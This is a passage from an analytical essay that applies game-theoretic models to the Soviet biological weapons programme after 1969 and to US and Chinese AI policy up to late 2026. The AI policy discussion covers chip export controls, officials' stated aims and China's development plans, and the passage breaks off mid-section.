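On 25 November 1969, the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. By 1972 it had destroyed its stockpiles and was converting its laboratories to other research. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. We therefore know how one superpower responded when its rival stopped. Historians of the 1955 disarmament talks can only infer how each side would have responded, because neither disarmed.

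### From the American renunciation to the Russian admission

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975 (National Academies, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling*).

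According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. It describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the work. Soviet leaders had therefore already approved the expansion when they signed the ban, so they did not sign it in good faith. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in February 1975, it claimed to have no biological weapons, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

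In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over parts of the city and six villages beyond it. The Soviet government covered up the cause. When American diplomats protested, Soviet officials accused them of harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers.

The director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. Between May 1990 and July 1991, the two governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to end it. Leitenberg finds that Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention, and on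 11 April he issued a decree ending the programme.

### What the choice to race can show

Because the United States had stopped, the Soviet Union could either race alone (DC) or stop too (CC), and it chose to race. A government with stag hunt preferences would have stopped if it had believed that the American programme was over.

Suppose an observer first gives the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock a one-in-three chance each. If the observer is certain that Moscow believed in the American halt, the stag hunt is ruled out and the other two rise to 50 per cent each. If the observer is certain that Moscow did not, the probabilities don't change, because a government in any of the three games would have raced. If the observer thinks Moscow was equally likely to have believed in the halt or not, the stag hunt falls to 20 per cent and the others rise to 40 per cent each.

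The prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock stay level in every case. With no inspectors to catch it, a government in either game would have cheated.

The Soviet signature is even weaker evidence of Soviet preferences than the racing is. A signature on an unverified treaty, like a conciliatory speech, can help a government in any of the three games, so it does not show that the government wants restraint. The American signature also proves little by itself, because the United States had already decided to do most of what the convention required. The American decision in 1969 to give up the weapons without a treaty is much better evidence of American preferences.

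### Did Moscow believe that the United States had stopped?

The United States let American and foreign journalists watch it dispose of its biological weapons, and it invited Soviet officials to see the former laboratories. Zilinskas describes an August 1972 visit by four officials under Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial, and an American reporter wondered whether the visitors suspected that weapons research was continuing.

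American intelligence had given the Soviets a reason to believe that the US programme continued. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg reports that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and that it ended by the middle of that year. CISSM lists as an open question whether the Americans sent a final message to correct the story or just stopped sending information. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

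The Central Committee approved the expansion a few months after the deception ended, so the false reports arrived in time to influence it. Historians disagree about whether they did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the two leading historians of the programme, interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists for their 900-page history, published in 2012. They called the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book. They thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger passage from them, suggesting that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme.

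Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that he thought the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The two claims are compatible, since a government could decide to cheat for other reasons and then build more of one weapon because of a false report. Leitenberg bases his conclusion on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. He also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but those papers begin about fifteen years after the decision. CISSM adds that no informant had heard of the deception, and that no account of the proposal scientists sent to the Central Committee in 1971 mentions it. This is better evidence, though the accounts are second-hand and intelligence from a double agent would normally reach very few people.

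Soviet officials could also have believed in a secret American programme without the FBI's influence. All the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still working on biological weapons and that they therefore had to do the same. According to CISSM, the KGB never presented evidence.

At least one senior Soviet manager seems to have believed that the American programme had continued. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reports that the Soviets assumed this, and that Ken Alibek, a leading official of Biopreparat, visited the former American weapons centre at Fort Detrick in December 1991. Alibek defected the next year, and The Independent reports that he attributes his change of heart to something that happened on that trip. This is his own account, and a defector has reasons to present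 his past work as sincere.

But Alibek did not make the decision in 1971, and it is much less clear what the people at the top believed. Zilinskas argues that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence saw the raw reports and must have known that the American programme was over. They may not have told anyone else. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win money for their projects, and civilian leaders had few ways to check. The Politburo may therefore have believed that the American programme was continuing even though its intelligence chiefs knew it had ended.

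If so, the Politburo's conduct fits a stag hunt played without assurance that the other side will cooperate. It would not have needed to be certain that the Americans were cheating. If the ranks in the stag hunt table are treated as amounts, a government does better by racing once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be racing. The intelligence chiefs' conduct does not fit a stag hunt, because they knew that the Americans had stopped.

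The belief was also very hard to disprove, because in one version the United States had closed its government laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Visiting a closed laboratory could not settle the matter. Still, Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence searched from 1971 to 1992 without finding any place where an American programme could have been. In January 1992, just after the visit to the United States, the military officials in charge of the Soviet programme advised Yeltsin to continue it. Fear of a secret American programme does not easily explain advice given that late, but the advice is only weak evidence of what Brezhnev's Politburo believed twenty years earlier.

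### Why the programme grew

All the Soviet documents from the time of the decision to expand the programme remain classified, so any account of the motives relies heavily on inference. Zilinskas identifies six factors. A programme begun in 1928 provided an institutional base, and a large civilian industry provided cover. Prominent scientists lobbied for the expansion. The armed forces liked to acquire any new military technology that appeared in the West, and their planners thought the balance of power favoured the United States. Moscow also had a good chance of keeping the programme secret, which would have been much harder if the convention had kept the inspections Britain had proposed.

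The scientists' motives had little to do with the United States. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas repeats a possibly apocryphal remark attributed to Ovchinnikov, that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines: "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." An American threat made the request more persuasive, so Ovchinnikov had a reason to claim there was one whether or not he believed it.

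For the generals, a secret weapon offered the advantage of surprise, because other countries could not prepare a defence against a weapon they didn't know about. CISSM similarly explains that the end of the American programme gave Moscow a chance to gain a unilateral advantage. On this view, the Soviet Union expanded its programme because it believed the United States had stopped, which rules out a stag hunt.

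A third possibility is that the United States was not the main rival. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, China had not signed the convention, and many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China. A Soviet government that wanted the weapons for that purpose would have kept them however thoroughly the Americans disarmed, and a two-player game would misdescribe its choice. Leitenberg thinks Europe was also a target, because the delivery systems could not reach the United States apart from Alaska. The question is still open. The Federation of American Scientists' review quotes the two historians admitting that they could not settle some of the most important questions, including this one.

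### The choice that Moscow never faced

After 1969, Soviet leaders never had to choose between a race in which both countries built biological weapons (DD) and a ban that both kept (CC), so their conduct cannot show whether they were in a Deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. The United States did not restart its programme when it began to suspect Soviet cheating, and in 1990 American and British diplomats told Moscow that they wanted to settle the matter quietly. The Soviet Union could therefore continue its programme alone, which is the best outcome for it in both games.

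The inspections of the 1990s are limited as evidence in the same way. In September 1992, Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories in a reciprocal arrangement. Russian negotiators then insisted on agreeing rules and definitions before any military visits, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. The talks ended in 1996 with the Russian laboratories still closed to inspectors. Refusing verified restraint is good evidence of Deadlock only when the refusal would lead the rival to resume racing, and Russia had little reason to fear that.

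Some indirect evidence bears on the missing comparison. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, claimed that before 1969, when both countries had programmes, the Soviet one was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. If he was right, the command saw little value in a two-sided race. The generals were also interested in surprise, which is worth less against a rival that is working on the same weapons and on defences against them. Both points suggest a prisoner's dilemma. But new genetic techniques appeared at about the time the Americans stopped, and they could have revived Soviet interest even if the American programme had continued.

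Ovchinnikov and his colleagues look more like Deadlock players, because their laboratories would have received funding in a mutual race but not under a verified ban. Brezhnev's preferences are harder to determine. Zilinskas quotes him as telling the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would cooperate with the capitalists for a while but continue "massive military programs" until it could gain the upper hand. A leader who wants the upper hand prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, but he might still prefer mutual restraint to a race he could lose.

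Later leaders' preferences may have mattered less than those of the officials who ran the programme. In November 1986, when negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty that would allow inspectors into Soviet sites, the Politburo began to discuss destroying the biological stockpiles but keeping the rest of the programme. The military and Biopreparat delayed even that until late 1989. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which the Soviet leadership debated the cover-up. Military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, according to Leitenberg, and Yeltsin never dismissed the officials he had promised to remove.

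The most useful document would be a Soviet paper on the inspections in the British draft. It would suggest Deadlock if Moscow opposed them to protect a programme it wanted whatever the Americans did, and a prisoner's dilemma if Moscow only wanted to be able to cheat. Soviet leaders might also simply have disliked having foreign inspectors in the country.

Without such a paper, opposition to inspections is weak evidence. The United States had given up its own biological weapons three decades before 2001, when it rejected a draft agreement on verifying compliance with the convention after six years of negotiations. The convention still has no inspection system. In 2022 its members set up a working group to consider ways of strengthening the convention, and Dando and Whitby (2024) quote the conference's president as saying that verification would be open for discussion.

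## The United States: the aim of dominance and the chip export controls

When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, Soviet leaders had to decide whether to race alone. American leaders have never faced that choice in AI, because China has not stopped building more capable systems. The evidence about what they would do comes from their stated aims and their policy on China's access to advanced chips, which AI companies need to train and run their models. This evidence suggests that the United States would probably keep going if China stopped. It is much weaker evidence that the United States would refuse a verified halt that bound both countries. Here, "limit" means such a halt unless the text names another.

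### What officials say they want

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This replaced an older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. Unlike the older aim, the new one gives a country no reason to ease off if its rival stalls.

Most later statements of the US aim resemble Sullivan's. The table sorts six of them by whether the aim depends on what China does. The January 2025 statement comes from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's September 2026 remarks, and the two November statements appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*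 and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Date | Source | Aim | Depends on China's conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Sullivan | "as large of a lead as possible" | No |
| January 2025 | Biden White House | The world's AI should run "on American rails" | Mostly not, though hostile states' misuse of AI is one reason given |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy | American dominance in AI | No |
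| September 2026 | Trump | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | No |
| November 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | A lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models | Yes |
| November 2026 | Trump | "joint guardrails" with Xi, because AI "may be too super" | Yes |

The unconditional aims fit a prisoner's dilemma or a Deadlock better than a stag hunt, but they are only modest evidence that Washington would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint (DC over CC), because these officials all thought China was racing and none was addressing what to do if it stopped.

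Objections to domestic regulation are even less informative. According to KJZZ, Trump had long insisted that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead. That is an argument against one-sided restraint (CD), and it doesn't show what he would think of a joint halt.

A government can also want to lead without wanting to race. The United States leads in the most advanced models by months, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research centre. A halt that kept both countries at their current levels would preserve that lead, while a cap that let China reach the American level would erase it.

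In the earlier example with an 80 per cent American chance of winning and a 5 per cent risk, a joint race is worth 21.5 to the United States and −64 to China. Suppose the halt is a freeze, worth 25 to the United States, which keeps its lead, and −10 to China, which stays behind. Both countries would prefer the freeze to the race. An official who insists on leadership has therefore rejected some limits, but perhaps not all. Sullivan's wording is harder to reconcile with a freeze than Trump's, because a freeze would stop the lead from growing.

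### Advocates of decisive advantage

People outside the administration have argued more openly for a decisive advantage, though whether anyone could gain one is disputed. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner titled a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* "The free world must prevail". He foresees a deal with China, but only once an American victory is clear and Beijing has no better option. The deal would set the terms on which the race ends, rather than replace the race with mutual restraint.

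Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defended the chip controls in January 2025 because they could preserve an American lead over China, perhaps a lasting one. He worried about what an authoritarian government would do with the most powerful AI. A Chinese pause would stop that danger from growing, but China would still have the same government, so his argument depends only partly on how fast China builds.

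In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts. A country could pursue that goal even if its rival had stopped. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta competes with Chinese AI companies, so he has a commercial reason to want both.

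None of these people can commit the United States to anything. Their views are evidence of the government's preferences only as far as officials act on them. The policy closest to their advice is the attempt to keep advanced chips out of China.

### Controls that hold China back

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It issued the first broad restrictions on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and exports for use in supercomputers or chipmaking, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS later said it was responding to China's strategy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces, and called the chips "critical for military advantage".

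BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. According to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), a law firm's summary, the December rules were meant to further impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, but BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) also announced steps to strengthen other chip controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes the controls as having expanded progressively since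 2022 "in fits and starts".

The chip export controls fit a prisoner's dilemma and a Deadlock equally well, because in both games a government that is racing does better against a weaker rival. The controls also fit a stag hunt in which the government has given up hope that its rival will stop. If the government in a stag hunt still had hope, it would probably hesitate to impose them, because they are likely to convince the rival that the two countries are in a race.

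The controls are expensive, which shows that Washington takes the competition seriously. Opponents such as Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argue that the controls shut American firms out of a huge market and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. But a government might accept these drawbacks out of fear as readily as out of ambition.

Controls can also change which game a government is in. If the risk stays at 5 per cent and controls raise the American chance of winning from 60 to 80 per cent, the value of a joint race rises from −7 to 21.5 for the United States and falls from about −36 to −64 for China. Before the controls, both countries preferred a joint halt and were in a prisoner's dilemma. Afterwards, China wants a halt even more, but the United States prefers the joint race and is in Deadlock. A government that adopts controls out of fear, while sincerely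 hoping for a treaty, could therefore lose interest in the treaty because the controls worked.

A government that wanted joint restraint could offer to relax the controls in exchange for a Chinese limit on AI. The United States apparently made no such offer when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the two sides did not discuss chip controls. This is slight evidence that the US government values the controls for their own sake, though it may only have thought it was the wrong time for a bargain.

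### Selling chips to the rival

The Trump administration restricted the best chips but began to license sales of weaker ones. In April 2025 it started to require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July it agreed to grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, but not its most advanced line, Blackwell.

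The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. Under its conditions, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. According to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), the government takes 25 per cent in return for allowing the H200 sales.

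Selling chips fits poorly with seeking a decisive advantage. With a 5 per cent risk, each percentage point of the American chance of winning is worth about 1.4 on the earlier scale, where a safe victory is worth 100. If H200 sales lowered that chance by five points, the United States would lose about 7 on that scale. No plausible share of the revenue from Nvidia's sales is worth 7 per cent of what advocates of decisive advantage think is at stake. A government that allows the sales must believe either that much less is at stake than those advocates think or that the sales hardly affect the chance of winning.

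The US government might even believe that selling chips to China helps it stay ahead. Caputo and Curi report that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, that selling China less powerful chips discourages it from developing its own and keeps it dependent on the United States. Trump said on 20 November 2026 that if America does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Anyone who accepts this argument can sell chips and still want to win outright. But the Chinese have ordered few H200s, so the sales have created little dependence so far.

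The sales are therefore some evidence against a Deadlock based on the hope of dominance, but not against one based on growth, because a joint halt would also reduce US earnings from chip sales.

They also suggest that the United States will ease some of its technological rivalry in exchange for gains elsewhere. CSIS gives another example from December 2025, when the administration paused plans to punish China for the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign because officials feared damaging a trade deal. The campaign may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. If Washington makes such trades, issue linkage could work even on a government in Deadlock, though selling an older chip is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping.

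### The restrictions of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies can use American chips without owning them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

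BIS had already clarified on 31 May 2026 that its licence requirements apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But that guidance concerned shipments of chips to those subsidiaries, and a company that rents access to chips receives no shipment.

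The rule of 16 November took effect three days later and closed much of this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

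Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington thinks buyers there may pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) states that American companies in those countries are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use are also exempt.

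The exemption for recommendation systems suggests that the rule targets the most capable AI rather than the Chinese economy in general. The rule is therefore better evidence of American thinking about the AI race than a broad trade sanction would be. But like the earlier controls, it fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a Deadlock, because it weakens China and offers China nothing in exchange for restraint.

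The government stretched its powers to issue the rule. WilmerHale's law firm briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that export rules do not cover renting out computing power. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed legislation.

Domestic politics may explain the urgency better than any change in Washington's aims in the race. Huang had resigned four days earlier, in a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. On the day Huang resigned, three Republican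 committee chairmen in the House called for Congress to add four chip-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to the National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. This pressure might have led the administration to act whatever its long-term aim.

### Bessent, Lutnick and "the US preference"

The rule came out under the Commerce Department's name, but BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The announcement made public a dispute that had lasted for months.

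Caputo and Curi base their account of the dispute on interviews with six unnamed senior sources. Trump approved action against suspected diversions of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, and each time Lutnick's department failed to carry it out. At the November meeting, the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the trade representative supported Bessent. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war. The others replied that China was already doing to the United States what he feared.

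On 13 November, Bessent complained on television that four departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). Commerce moved against Megaspeed on 23 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026).

The sources had a reason to blame Lutnick, because they spoke during a scandal over who had let the chips through. His spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him at the meeting. Lutnick also dismissed as false a CBS report that his department's investigations had nearly stopped in 2025. ABC Color's *Secretario de Comercio niega interferencia en pesquisa sobre desvío de chips* (2026) reports the denial and adds that senators were to question him on 17 December. Still, the rule's unusual authorship supports the main claim that Commerce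 did not want to issue it.

Trump's own position is also hard to determine. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* quotes him as saying "above A100s", which refers to an older chip. The H200 is more advanced than both, and Trump had approved its sale. A week later Bessent called the H200 the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, and credited Trump with a "very firm line". On the same day, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

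This makes it risky to infer US preferences from US conduct. An observer in October 2026 might have concluded from the missing controls that the US government did not much mind China getting the chips. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, the president and most of his national security officials did mind, but one department was blocking the controls. Conversely, the November rule could make a divided government look determined.

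Yet the dispute has little to do with Deadlock, because Bessent and Lutnick disagree about whether selling or withholding chips serves the United States better while the race continues. Neither position implies a view on whether it should continue. Bessent fears Chinese models, and a joint halt would stop them from improving. Lutnick wants to keep selling chips, and a halt would shrink the market for them. So Bessent, though tougher on China, could be more willing to accept a treaty. This is only a guess from their stated reasons, and it would be wrong if Bessent also wants an American lead for other purposes.

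If a department can hold up a presidential decision from May to November, it could also hold up a limit on AI that Washington had agreed to in a treaty. China would then have to judge whether the United States was cheating or only disorganised. But the president can get around a reluctant department, as he did by having the Treasury and the National Security Council write the rule.

The Senate can block a treaty, which also makes it harder to treat the United States as a single player. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, complained on 1 December that the country had spent billions "trying to contain China's access to advanced chips", according to The Business Times' *Senator says US Commerce Secretary Lutnick will not testify on Nvidia*. Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren have also criticised the delay. Both parties evidently want tighter controls, but it is unclear how senators from either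 party would vote on a halt that also bound China.

### A lead for its own sake, or because China will not stop

On one reading of this record, Washington wants to lead in AI regardless of what China does. Administrations of both parties have stated this aim without conditions, although they disagree on most other AI policy. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have applied worldwide, which seems broader than fear of China alone would require, though the risk of smuggling through third countries explains part of its scope.

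The history of the controls also shows no link to Chinese restraint. BIS tightened them as it found loopholes, and the Trump administration loosened them after lobbying by Nvidia and tightened them again during a scandal. The United States did not offer in any of these cases to ease the controls if China accepted a limit on AI. If a government were racing only because its rival was, one might expect it to describe what would allow it to stop.

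*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also supports this reading, concluding that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is correct, American companies are already racing towards it largely alone and their government is letting them, much as the Soviet Union built biological weapons after the United States had stopped. But the comparison works only if American leaders also believe that China is not racing, and most of them talk as if it were racing as hard as it can.

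On the other reading, the United States wants the lead because it has no better protection. Officials cited the Chinese military's access to civilian technology to justify the first controls, and Bessent cites Chinese cyberattacks to justify the lead. No authority above the two countries could enforce a Chinese promise to stop. Until there is a treaty that Washington trusts, even a US government that badly wanted one would insist on staying ahead, and would have little reason to qualify its slogans by saying what it might do under such a treaty.

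This reading would also explain Trump's apparent change of mind. He opposed regulation at home because it would help China overtake the United States, and then agreed with Xi to work on guardrails for both countries. A leader who objects only to one-sided restraint would behave this way, but so would one who expected to give up nothing under joint guardrails.

The evidence somewhat favors the first reading on whether the United States would race even if China did not, because official statements of US aims rarely mention anything China could do to make the race unnecessary. This makes a stag hunt the least likely of the three games for Washington, but it does not distinguish Deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma.

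Deadlock differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in ranking a joint race (DD) above a joint halt (CC), and most of the evidence does not bear on that comparison. The chip controls, the calls to win and the complaints about regulation all concern how to do well in a race that their proponents take as given. The H200 sales are indirect evidence, suggesting that Trump values the prize less than Aschenbrenner does, but an interest in selling chips is also a reason to dislike a halt. Bessent's defensive case for the lead is slightly more useful, because a verified halt would serve his stated purpose about as well as winning would, and with less risk.

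Trump's remark about joint guardrails comes closest, because it concerns limits on both countries, but he did not say what those limits would be. Bessent described only one limit, that a person must be involved in any major military operation, and it would leave both countries free to build more capable AI as fast as they can. He told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition".

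## China: catching up, self-reliance and the call for global governance

The Chinese government's published plans for AI would mostly still make sense if the United States stopped building more capable systems. Officials in Beijing want AI to grow the economy, and they want to depend less on American technology. An American pause would achieve neither aim, so China would probably keep developing AI during one. It is harder to say whether China would use the pause to race to superintelligence. The official plans do not name superintelligence as a goal, but some of the country's largest AI companies do.

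### What the official plans ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It called for China to keep level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. Like most American statements about dominance, the 2030 target does not depend on what rivals do. But it covers a whole industry, from factories to hospitals, and a country could meet it without building superintelligence.

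In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, that China should face up to its weaknesses in AI, rely on its own strength, and concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. He wanted research to lead to practical uses. He also asked for systems to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies, so that AI would stay safe, reliable and controllable.

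The State Council turned the emphasis on practical use into targets that August, in a policy called AI Plus. The policy calls for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with models well behind the best American ones.

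China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan gives the United Nations a leading role and promotes open-source models, help for developing countries, and cooperation on safety testing. It does not propose a limit on how capable AI may become.

The main goal in these texts is to spread AI through the economy, with self-reliance as a condition for doing so. They don't rule out superintelligence, and "leading the world" could come to include it if officials decided that it mattered.

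Chinese officials and party writers said much more about the dangers of AI in 2026. In July their tone had still changed little. *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"; Wen, 2026), a commentary in the party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, called AI a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's risks. According to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*, Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, and then about cyber threats to personal data, but he did not mention human extinction.

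A day later, a Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework, which warned of a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. On 16 November *Qiushi* went further, warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

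### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt that a race is under way. The secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible in AI, and Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some people who tell this story probably believe it, but others, particularly in the technology industry, may exaggerate the threat because they gain from competitive policies.

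This describes Chinese government texts well, but not Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. He described AGI as only the starting point, and the final stage as AI that improves itself and surpasses human abilities. Alibaba had already planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on AI and cloud computing, and Wu said it would spend more.

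Other companies have since made similar remarks. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and jacquesthibs quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist as calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, which calls for joint US–China work on AI safety, Xiao (2026) notes that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Zhipu now discuss AGI in public. Both also stressed safety testing and responsible deployment.

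jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. Alibaba's roadmap is an obvious exception, unless Wu was mainly advertising. He runs a large cloud business, and customers who expect superintelligence will want more computing power.

The companies' ambitions are weak evidence of what Beijing wants. Beijing could restrain the companies and has let them continue, but officials who do not expect superintelligence would see no reason to stop a company from promising it.

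Spending also casts doubt on the idea that the two countries are in an all-out race. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that private AI investment in the United States is about 23 times China's. This leaves out Chinese state funding, so the real gap is smaller. Chinese companies have also achieved a lot with less money. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a widely used ranking.

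The evidence therefore supports the claim that superintelligence is not yet a goal of Chinese government policy, but not the stronger claim that only Americans promote a race to build it.

### Why a follower might refuse to stop now

A freeze preserves the gap between the two countries, so the one that is behind may refuse it today but accept the same limit once it has caught up. A government that simply preferred the race would refuse in both cases.

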